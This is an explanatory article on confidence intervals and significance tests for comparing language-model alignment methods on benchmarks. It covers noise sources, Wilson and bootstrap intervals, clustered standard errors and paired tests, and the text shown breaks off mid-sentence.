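# Confidence intervals and significance tests for comparing alignment methods on language model benchmarks

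## What is compared, and where the noise comes from

An alignment method is a training procedure that makes a pretrained language model follow instructions, preferences or safety rules. To compare two such methods, researchers usually train a model with each, test both models on the same benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a rule for grading the answers) and compare their average grades. Suppose a paper reports 80% for a model trained with a new method and 77% for one trained with an older method, on 500 questions. The gap of 3 percentage points amounts to 15 questions. A reader cannot tell from the averages alone whether the new method would still lead with another 500 questions, a second round of answers to the same questions, or a second round of training.

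### From a method to a score

The methods differ mainly in what the model learns from. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on example answers that people have written or selected. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a frozen reference model as the baseline. DPO has many variants. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) lists KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and SimPO, which drops the frozen model and corrects for answer length.

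In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers during training and learns to favor those that earn a high reward. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes the traditional approach, in which developers first train a separate reward model on human comparisons and then tune the language model against it with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rates each answer against others that the model gave to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to estimate expected reward.

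A benchmark can only test an alignment method through a checkpoint, which is one set of model weights produced by a single training run.

A checkpoint's score then depends on several decisions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, lists the choice of questions, the format of the prompts, the way of querying the model and the scoring of its output. Li's main benchmark, GSM8K, is a simple case. It has 1,319 school mathematics problems. The model writes out a solution to each, a program extracts the final answer and gives 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not, and the score is the average of those marks. Even here, two scores are comparable only if they were produced under the same grading rule. One model of 3 billion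 parameters scored 10.69% when the program required the expected answer format and 62.9% when it searched the text more flexibly.

### Where the variation comes from

**Questions.** The benchmark's 500 questions are a sample of the many similar questions that could have been asked. Some questions are harder for a model than others, so a different sample would give it a different score. This variation is called question noise, and it affects even a model that always gives the same answer to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. If A has a 50% chance of getting each newly drawn question right, its number of right answers has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5, so a lead of two is not unusual.

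**Sampled answers.** A language model writes by drawing each next piece of text from a probability distribution, so it may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. This variation is answer noise. A setting called temperature controls how random these draws are. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely next piece, its answers often vary between runs because the hardware and software introduce small differences. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites shifts of up to nine points from this cause. When the model acts as an agent, its environment can add further randomness, as the blog post *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* points out.

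**The training seed.** Training also involves random draws, and a number called the seed fixes them. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets the starting values of some of the trained weights and the order of the training data. Everything else stays the same, so the spread between runs shows how much results vary when the method doesn't change. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also include variation from the sample of training data and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which a seed comparison usually holds fixed. Scores also depend on when training stops. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), scores on the science benchmark ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points among the last 30 saved versions of models with a billion parameters.

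**Prompt wording.** The same question can be phrased and laid out in many ways, and the effect of these choices varies widely. Messing cites earlier work in which formatting alone produced a spread of 76 points, but in his own test on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, wording accounted for 0.5% of the variance. His five wordings were close paraphrases, most written by a language model, and he regards his estimates as a lower bound.

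When a program can't check an answer, another language model, called a judge, often grades it. When Messing had three judges classify 141 responses from a safety benchmark, their disagreement over which particular responses were safe accounted for 44% of the total variance, about ten times the share due to prompt wording.

A longer benchmark reduces only some of this noise. Question noise and answer noise affect each question separately, so they tend to average out over many questions. But a seed, a prompt template or a judge affects many questions at once. If an unlucky training run has left a checkpoint slightly worse at arithmetic, it will be worse on 5,000 arithmetic problems as well as on 500.

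Some of the variation also cancels out when two models are compared. If a prompt template lowers both models' scores by two points, or a judge is equally harsh with both, the difference between the scores stays the same. The comparison is affected only by the part of each effect that the models do not share, for example when a template suits one model but not the other.

### The law of total variance

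Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and it has the convenience that independent parts add up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this to separate question noise from answer noise. Take question *i*. Let x_i be the average score the model would get if it answered that question endlessly often, and let ε_i be the amount by which a single try departs from that average. The observed score is then s_i = x_i + ε_i. Write σ_i² for the variance of ε_i, and E for an average over questions. The law of total variance gives

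Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ_i²]

or, in words, total variance = question variance + mean answer variance. For the average score over *n* independently chosen questions, with one answer to each, both parts shrink in proportion to the number of questions:

Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / n

Miller works through a model whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Its question variance is 1/12 and its mean answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. A model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half has a question variance of 1/4 and an answer variance of zero. These values are reversed for a model that has an even chance on every question. All three models average 50%, and a single answer per question can't distinguish them, because right-or-wrong marks with an average of *p* always have a total variance of p(1 − p). An evaluator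 has to ask the same questions more than once to see how the total divides.

Real benchmarks differ in how much of their noise comes from the questions and how much from the answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* compares two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One is solving word problems about small tables, and the other is judging whether an argument is valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent from one try to the next, but their success varied more from question to question. Temperature also changes the split. Wang found that on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, question noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and answer noise was larger at 0.8, while the total hardly changed.

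Those formulas take the checkpoint as given. If the training run could also have gone differently, a second application of the same law puts one more term in front:

Var(average score) = training-seed variance + (question variance + mean answer variance) / n

Here training-seed variance is the variance across training runs of the score each checkpoint would get on all questions of this kind, and the two terms in the bracket are averages over runs. Only the bracket is divided by the number of questions, so a longer benchmark does not reduce the contribution of training-seed variance, which shrinks only when scores are averaged over more training runs.

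### Standard errors, intervals, p-values and power

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation the estimate would have if the measurement were repeated many times. For an average score of 80% on 500 questions, it is about 1.8 points if each repetition draws new questions.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. In simple cases it extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. The share of intervals that actually contain the true value is called their coverage, and it falls below 95% when the calculation omits a source of variation. In one of Messing's tasks, rating the ideology of texts on a scale, coverage was 49% when the intervals ignored variation from the choice of prompt and judge, and 93% when they included it.

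A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true difference between the two models or methods is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, emphasise that the p-value depends on those other assumptions too. A p-value may be small because the methods differ, or because the analyst treated related questions as independent or reported only the one favourable benchmark out of six. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

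Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that the test detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even if two laboratories each test the same real improvement with 80% power, both will find it significant at most 64% of the time, and only one will 32% of the time.

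The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two methods are equally good, so it can't be the probability that they are. People often read it that way, and take p = 0.03 to mean a 3% chance that the methods are equally good. How much to believe a significant result also depends on how many of the methods people try are real improvements. Suppose 10 of 100 new methods are better than the old one and the other 90 are equal to it, and each is tested with 80% power at the 0.05 level. On average, the tests will find a significant difference for 8 of the 10 and 4.5 of the 90, so more than a third of the significant results will be false.

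A p-value above 0.05 does not show that two methods perform equally well, because the benchmark is often too small to detect a difference. A confidence interval makes this uncertainty visible. For example, if the interval for the difference runs from −2 to +8 points, it includes zero but also improvements that most developers would value highly.

Training in statistics does not reliably prevent these errors. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the hypothesis's probability. In research with Australian students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a test,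 compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. That is a good reason to report the interval, though people in the reviewed studies misread intervals too.

### What a comparison can claim

All of these quantities refer to an imagined repetition of the measurement. The analyst has to decide what would change in that repetition, and the choice depends on the claim.

The most modest claim is the **benchmark claim**, that this checkpoint beats that one on these questions. A repetition would use the same questions, so their unequal difficulty is not noise. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the example of a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 50% every time, so an interval that allows for question noise would show uncertainty where there is none.

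The **skill claim** is the broader claim that one checkpoint beats another on questions of this kind. Here the benchmark is treated as a sample from what Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls a "question universe", so chance in which questions were drawn adds noise. NIST calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, and notes that two models can differ significantly in the first but not the second. Confusing the targets can make an interval too wide or too narrow. Ye cites work on coding benchmarks in which each model answered every problem repeatedly. An interval that pooled all the answers was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

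A paper on alignment methods seems better off making a claim about skill than about the fixed benchmark, because people don't adopt a training procedure for the sake of 500 particular prompts. Ye considers a fixed benchmark appropriate for comparing two models on the same problems. Wang's view, which seems the better one here, is that this approach should be kept for special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of important open problems, because elsewhere people care about the ability behind the score. A claim about skill treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population, but benchmark developers rarely sample questions at random, and Miller himself describes the population as hypothetical. A confidence interval for skill therefore applies, at most, to questions that the same process of writing and selecting might have produced.

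Both claims concern two particular checkpoints. The **method claim**, which methods papers normally make in their titles and abstracts, is that one method beats the other when training is repeated. Inferring it from one run of each method assumes that a second run would return the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* identifies this assumption in its authors' earlier comparisons. Wang shows how the inference can go wrong by comparing checkpoints that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, the tests found significant differences more often than chance would allow. The tests were correct that some checkpoints were better than others, but all the checkpoints came from the same method.

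| Source of variation | Benchmark claim: this checkpoint beats that one on these questions | Skill claim: it does so on questions of this kind | Method claim: the method beats the other when training is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sampled answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training seed | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt wording | No, but state the prompt | Yes, unless the claim names one prompt | Yes, unless the claim names one prompt |
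| Judge model, where one grades | No, but name the judge | Yes, unless the claim names the judge | Yes, unless the claim names the judge |

A claim about a method could be limited to one fixed benchmark, which would leave out question noise, but papers seldom make such a narrow claim. If a judge model grades the same answer differently on different calls, that variation counts as part of the noise from sampling answers, whatever the claim. Messing regards the prompts he used as a sample from the many possible wordings, so an evaluator can reduce their effect by averaging over more of them. He regards judges and temperatures as deliberate choices, not samples from a population, and recommends reporting how the result changes from one choice to another.

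The table also helps in interpreting other people's error bars. The spread over repeated runs of one checkpoint on the same questions contains only answer noise, so it supports a benchmark claim at most. Wang criticizes the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for reporting confidence intervals of this kind. A standard error computed from thousands of questions is just as easy to misread, because it looks reassuringly small but leaves out the variation due to the training seed.

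For the models with 80% and 77%, the benchmark claim needs no statistical test if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, since 400 correct answers is more than 385. The skill claim depends on how often the two checkpoints disagree on individual questions, which cannot be calculated from the average scores. The method claim cannot be tested with one checkpoint from each method, even with another 5,000 questions, because there is no way to estimate how much scores vary between training runs.

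## Confidence intervals for one benchmark score

The model that scored 80% on 500 questions would probably score a little more or less on another 500 of the same kind. An evaluator can estimate the size of this variation from the results on the first 500. The usual calculation takes one line and works well on large benchmarks, but it tends to give confidence intervals that are too narrow, sometimes with zero width, on small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%.

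### The standard error of an average

Write s_1, …, s_n for the marks on *n* questions and s̄ for their average. For independent questions, the variance of s̄ is Var(s)/n, as before: adding up *n* marks multiplies the variance of a single mark by *n*, and dividing the sum by *n* divides it by n². The standard error is the square root of this. Nobody knows Var(s) exactly, but the spread of the observed marks gives an estimate:

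SE = √(Var(s) / n), where Var(s) ≈ Σ(s_i − s̄)² / (n − 1)

The divisor is n − 1 because marks lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one.

The central limit theorem turns this into an interval. It states that the average of many independent marks follows roughly a normal distribution (the bell curve), even if the marks themselves are only zeros and ones. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval is

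s̄ ± 1.96 × SE

Right-or-wrong marks have the variance p(1 − p) given earlier, because variance is the average square minus the squared average, and squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. With s̄ in place of *p*, the standard error has a short form:

SE = √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n)

If a model scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 500, which is 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 3.5 points to either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take 2,000 questions. The interval accounts for randomness in the choice of questions and in the model's answers, but not for variation between training runs with different seeds. An interval for the difference between two models needs a different calculation because both models answered the same questions.

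The short form is wrong when answers can earn partial credit. Squaring a fractional mark makes it smaller (0.5 becomes 0.25), while zeros and ones stay the same, so fractional marks vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. If every answer earns exactly 0.8, the true spread is zero, but the short form still gives 1.8 points. Miller found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the short form even for fractional scores, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

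Many published error bars extend only one standard error each way. Arawjo (2026), in the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found such bars, often unlabeled, in almost all the recent charts from AI developers that he looked at. A bar of this length captures the true value about 68% of the time, and doubling it gives roughly a 95% interval.

### Where the simple interval fails

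Suppose the benchmark has 30 questions and the model gets 24 right. The score is again 80%, the standard error is 7.3 points, and the interval runs from 66% to 94%, which is plausible. But if the model gets all 30 right, 1 − s̄ is zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The same problem occurs when a safety test of 100 prompts produces no unsafe answers, which is the result a safety team hopes for. The simple interval for the unsafe rate is then 0% to 0%, yet a model that answers 3% of such prompts unsafely has a 5% chance of giving no unsafe answers in 100 prompts.

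Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the central limit theorem on small benchmarks. On a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition, they found that some simple intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

Intervals that look normal can be wrong as well. A model whose true accuracy is 90% will get 29 or 30 out of 30 questions right about 18% of the time. With 29 right, the score is 96.7%, and the standard error shrinks to 3.3 points because it depends on the score. The interval then starts at 90.2% and misses the true value. With the rare intervals that fall entirely below 90% also counted as misses, the nominal 95% interval has only 81% coverage here.

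### Wilson and beta-binomial intervals

The Wilson interval avoids this by using a different standard error for each possible true value. It contains every accuracy θ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that θ itself would produce:

|s̄ − θ| ≤ z √(θ(1 − θ) / n), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

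[ s̄ + z²/(2n) ± z √( s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the lower end of the interval is 88.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 88.6% has a standard error of 5.8 points on 30 questions, so a perfect score is exactly 1.96 standard errors above its true accuracy.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the middle of the Wilson interval as the score the model would have after about four extra questions, half right and half wrong. The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut based on this idea. It adds two right and two wrong answers to the data, then applies the simple formula. The four extra answers hardly matter with 500 real questions, but with 30 they pull the interval noticeably towards 50%.

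The other common replacement is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about θ before seeing any data, and updates it with the results. In the beta-binomial model, the prior is a beta distribution and the number of right answers is binomial. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, then after *k* right answers out of *n* the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

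θ ~ Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Strictly speaking this is a credible interval. Given the prior, it has a 95% probability of containing θ, which is what many people wrongly take a confidence interval to mean. Any statistics package will compute both intervals in a line or two.

| Result | Simple interval | Wilson | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
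| 400 of 500 right | 76.5 to 83.5% | 76.3 to 83.3% | 76.3 to 83.3% |
| 24 of 30 right | 65.7 to 94.3% | 62.7 to 90.5% | 62.5 to 90.4% |
| 30 of 30 right | 100 to 100% | 88.6 to 100% | 88.8 to 99.9% |
| 0 of 100 unsafe | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0.03 to 3.6% |

In the last row, the Bayesian interval excludes zero even though the model gave no unsafe answers. This always happens when the interval is formed by cutting 2.5% from each end of the posterior. An evaluator can instead use the highest-density interval, which contains the most probable values and here runs from 0 to 2.9%.

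A third option, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage when questions are independent and scored right or wrong. This guarantee makes the interval wider. For 24 correct answers out of 30, it runs from 61.4% to 92.3%.

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often at smaller sizes. Coverage for the Wilson and beta-binomial intervals stayed close to 95% at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

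This design favours the beta-binomial interval because the simulated accuracies came from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior. A Bayesian interval then has the right average coverage by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the beta-binomial interval's coverage was generally at least as high as the simple interval's.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a harder test, fixing the true accuracy at each of twelve values between 2% and 98%. Coverage averaged about 95% for both the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval for single proportions, but in the worst setting it fell to 91% for Wilson and 81% for the Bayesian interval. Wilson therefore seems the safer default for a single right-or-wrong score.

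### The bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. It treats the observed marks as a stand-in for all the marks the model could have earned, and draws new benchmarks from them. For the model with 400 right answers out of 500, the percentile version works like this:

1. Draw 500 marks at random from the 500 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some questions will come up two or three times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
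2. Compute the average of the 500 drawn marks.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 1,000.
4. Sort the 1,000 averages. The 25th and the 975th are the ends of the 95% interval.

The method is most useful when the score isn't a plain average. Consider a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Precision is the share of its refusals that were justified, and recall is the share of harmful requests that it refused. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). No single question has an F1 score here, so there are no marks to put into the standard error formula. The bootstrap needs no formula. The evaluator resamples the questions and recomputes F1 each time. (Some reading benchmarks compute an F1 score for each answer from the words it shares with the reference and then average these. That is an ordinary average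 again.)

Advice seems to conflict on whether to bootstrap a plain average. Miller calls bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. Wang shows that the bootstrap and the formula give the same variance. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for benchmarks with fewer than 100 items.

These positions turn out to be compatible. A single draw from the observed marks has a variance of Σ(s_i − s̄)²/n, and the average of *n* such draws has that variance divided by *n*. Apart from the n − 1, this is the formula for the standard error. The bootstrap therefore takes a thousand repetitions to arrive at nearly the same number, and on small benchmarks it fails for the same reason. If all 30 answers are right, every resample is all right too, and the interval again has no width. Arawjo's coverage figures for right-or-wrong marks, averaged over his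 twelve accuracies, bear this out:

| Questions | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |

The first two rows never differ by more than 0.6 points, so the warning applies to the simple formula as much as to the bootstrap.

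The problem is worse when scores are closer to 0% or 100%. Seven of Arawjo's twelve accuracies were at most 10% or at least 90%. At an accuracy of 98%, a model gets all of 15 questions right 74% of the time, and both methods then return an interval of zero width. When Arawjo instead drew small samples from real benchmark results, the bootstrap interval contained the full benchmark's score 85.5% of the time with 15 questions and 94.9% with 80. For an evaluator with 80 questions and a score of 60%, the problem is small with either method.

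More elaborate versions of the bootstrap offer limited improvement. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version shifts the two percentiles to allow for bias and skew. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes a tool for large-scale evaluation, recommends BCa for its better coverage. In Arawjo's simulations with right-or-wrong marks, however, BCa intervals contained the true score 67.8% of the time with 15 questions and 92.9% with 100, about the same as percentile intervals.

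Anglin proposes a simpler repair, which is to add one or two invented right answers and as many wrong ones to the data before resampling, much as the Agresti-Coull interval does. For F1, Anglin adds invented cases to each of the four cells in the table of correct decisions against the model's decisions. Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method for F1, because the bootstrap also gave too little coverage for that score. They draw plausible values for the share of cases in each cell from a Dirichlet distribution (the beta distribution extended to more than two outcomes), compute F1 from each draw, and take percentiles of the results.

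### Questions that come in clusters

Everything so far assumes that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so a second question on the same passage adds less information than a question on a new passage.

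Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. Write s_ic for the mark on question *i* in cluster *c*. The formula adds a term for pairs of questions in the same cluster:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

Each product is positive when both marks lie on the same side of the average and negative when they lie on opposite sides. If marks within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. An equivalent calculation that is easier to program sums the deviations s_ic − s̄ within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root.

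Suppose the 500 questions are about 100 passages, five to each, and the model gets either all five right or all five wrong. For each of the 80 passages it gets right, the deviations add up to 5 × 0.2 = 1. For each of the other 20, they add up to 5 × (−0.8) = −4. The squares of these sums total 80 + 320 = 400 across all passages, and the square root of 400/500² is 0.04. The standard error is therefore 4.0 points, the same as for 100 independent questions, instead of the 1.8 points for 500 independent questions.

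Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. Miller measured both standard errors on the results of Anthropic models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

RACE-H is also a reading test, but it has only three or four questions per passage, and its ratio is close to 1. On DROP, the 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, because the variance is 3.05² ≈ 9.3 times as large.

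Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. For clusters of *m* questions each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. MGSM's ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

A bootstrap must also resample whole clusters. Its resamples should imitate the ways the benchmark could have turned out differently, and a new version of DROP would have new passages. If the evaluator resamples single questions, nearly every passage appears in every resample, so the bootstrap misses the variation due to the choice of passages. The result is the ordinary standard error, which in this case is too small by a factor of three. The evaluator should instead draw 588 whole passages with replacement, take all the questions that belong to each, and average the marks. Repeated answers to one question also form a cluster, and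 the simplest way to handle them is to average them first and treat the averages as the marks.

Clustered methods need a fair number of clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the effect of the number of templates on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each template for a school mathematics problem into many variants with different names and numbers. The study repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and compared each set's confidence interval with the score on the whole pool. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

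Resampling whole templates helped a good deal, giving 97% coverage with 50 templates and 93% with 20, but only 85% with 10. These figures come from one small mathematics model, and ρ was unusually high at about 0.74.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks and resampled whole repositories. The resulting confidence intervals had 91% coverage with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because resampling a single repository always gives the same tasks.

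When clusters are few, they don't provide enough information to estimate ρ, so Qiu estimated it from other questions or from other models' published results, and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With 10 templates, this made the interval 2.77 times as wide. Coverage rose to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic, but the correction was not enough for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds.

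Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives too little coverage on small benchmarks, and extend the beta-binomial model instead. Each cluster *t* gets its own accuracy θ_t, drawn from a distribution around the overall accuracy θ:

θ_t ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

A small *d* means that clusters differ a lot. The number of correct answers in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution. The method draws many pairs of θ and *d* from their priors, weights each pair by how probable it makes the observed results, and takes the interval from the weighted values of θ. In their simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every size, though the simulated data again followed the model's assumptions.

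Anglin adapts the analytic intervals by replacing *n* with the effective number of independent observations and 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the *t* distribution. With 10 clusters, this multiplier is usually 2.26.

A grouping counts as a cluster in this sense only if a new version of the benchmark would contain different groups. Reading passages qualify because a new version would have new ones, whereas subjects such as algebra would probably remain. Qiu tested both situations on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by sorting it into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each draw took all its problems from 12 of these groups, ordinary intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. When every draw kept the same mix of subjects and difficulties, they contained it 99% of the time.

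Clustering also matters for the safety test with no unsafe answers in 100 prompts. If the prompts are 10 harmful requests in 10 phrasings each, and the model treats all phrasings of a request alike, the 100 prompts carry only as much information as 10. Wilson's upper limit for the unsafe rate then rises from 3.7% to 28%. The clustered formula can't account for this, because all the deviations are zero when there are no unsafe answers.

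### Choosing a method

There is no agreed number of questions at which the simple formula becomes safe. Bowyer and colleagues avoid naming one because it depends on the score. Even with 500 questions, the simple interval and Wilson's differ visibly when 495 answers are right. The simple interval is 98.1% to 99.9%, and Wilson's is 97.7% to 99.6%. Since Wilson's interval is no harder to compute, it makes sense to use it for all independent right-or-wrong scores. Arawjo's software does not print any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

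For partial-credit scores and ratings on small benchmarks, Arawjo recommends computing an interval with the *t* distribution on the log-odds scale and then converting it back, so that it can't extend past the ends of the scoring scale. In his simulations with continuous scores, this interval's coverage was about 95% at every benchmark size from 15 to 100, while the percentile bootstrap's coverage rose from 86% to 94% over that range.

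In the table, "small" means fewer than a few hundred questions. For clustered data, it means fewer than about 20 clusters, regardless of how many questions they contain.

| Type of score | Small benchmark | Large benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson, or beta-binomial | Wilson; the simple formula is nearly identical unless the score is close to 0% or 100% |
| Partial credit or ratings | *t* interval on the log-odds scale | s̄ ± 1.96 × SE, with the variance estimated from the marks |
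| F1 and other scores that are not averages | Bayesian draws, or a bootstrap with invented cases added | Percentile bootstrap |
| Averages over clustered questions | Hierarchical beta-binomial model for right-or-wrong marks, or an interval widened with ρ from other data | Clustered standard error, or a bootstrap of whole clusters |

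## Paired tests for two models on the same questions

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. In the opening example with 500 questions, model A's score of 80% has a simple interval from 76.5% to 83.5%, and model B's score of 77% has one from 73.3% to 80.7%. The intervals overlap by about four points, and many readers would conclude from this that the models do not differ significantly. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this inference among the common misreadings of confidence intervals.

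### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the matter

For these two intervals not to overlap, the gap between the scores would have to exceed 3.5 + 3.7 = 7.2 points. That requirement is too strict. It allows for both scores missing their true values by the full margin in opposite directions, which rarely happens. For independent scores the variances add up, not the standard errors:

SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(1.79² + 1.88²) ≈ 2.6 points

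A gap of at least 1.96 × 2.6 = 5.1 points is therefore significant at the 0.05 level, even though the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 7.2 points. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, likewise notes that the p-value is below 0.05 when two intervals do not overlap, but can also be below 0.05 when they do.

Even 5.1 points is more than these models need, because the formula treats them as if they had answered different questions. They answered the same 500. If those happen to be hard ones, both scores suffer, and the difference between them changes much less than either score. How much of this shared luck cancels depends on how often the models succeed and fail together:

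| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 355 | 45 | 400 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

### The paired standard error

A paired test uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question, d_i = s_A,i − s_B,i. This is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of the d_i is the difference between the models' overall scores. As for any other average, its standard error is √(Var(d)/n), where n is the number of questions.

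To see where the gain comes from, write *a* and *b* for the amounts by which the two marks on a question depart from their own averages. Then (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, and averaging over the questions gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of the product *ab*. It is positive when the models tend to do well on the same questions. For right-or-wrong marks, it equals the share of questions both models get right minus the product of their scores, here 0.71 − 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.094. Hence

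Var(A − B) = 0.1600 + 0.1771 − 2 × 0.094 = 0.1491

The paired standard error can also be calculated from the disagreements. The average of d² is 75/500 = 0.15, and subtracting the squared average difference, 0.03² = 0.0009, leaves 0.1491. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the same result, 1.7 points.

| | Difference | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | −2.1 to 8.1 |
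| Paired | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | −0.4 to 6.4 |

*z* is the difference divided by its standard error, and it must exceed 1.96 for p to fall below 0.05. An unpaired analysis would need about 1,130 questions to match the precision of the paired analysis with 500. The interval still includes zero, so the evidence that A is better is suggestive at best, even if the claim is limited to these two checkpoints.

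Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the models' marks, 0.56 in this example. Anthropic found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. Miller asks authors to publish the correlation, because a reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the two ordinary ones:

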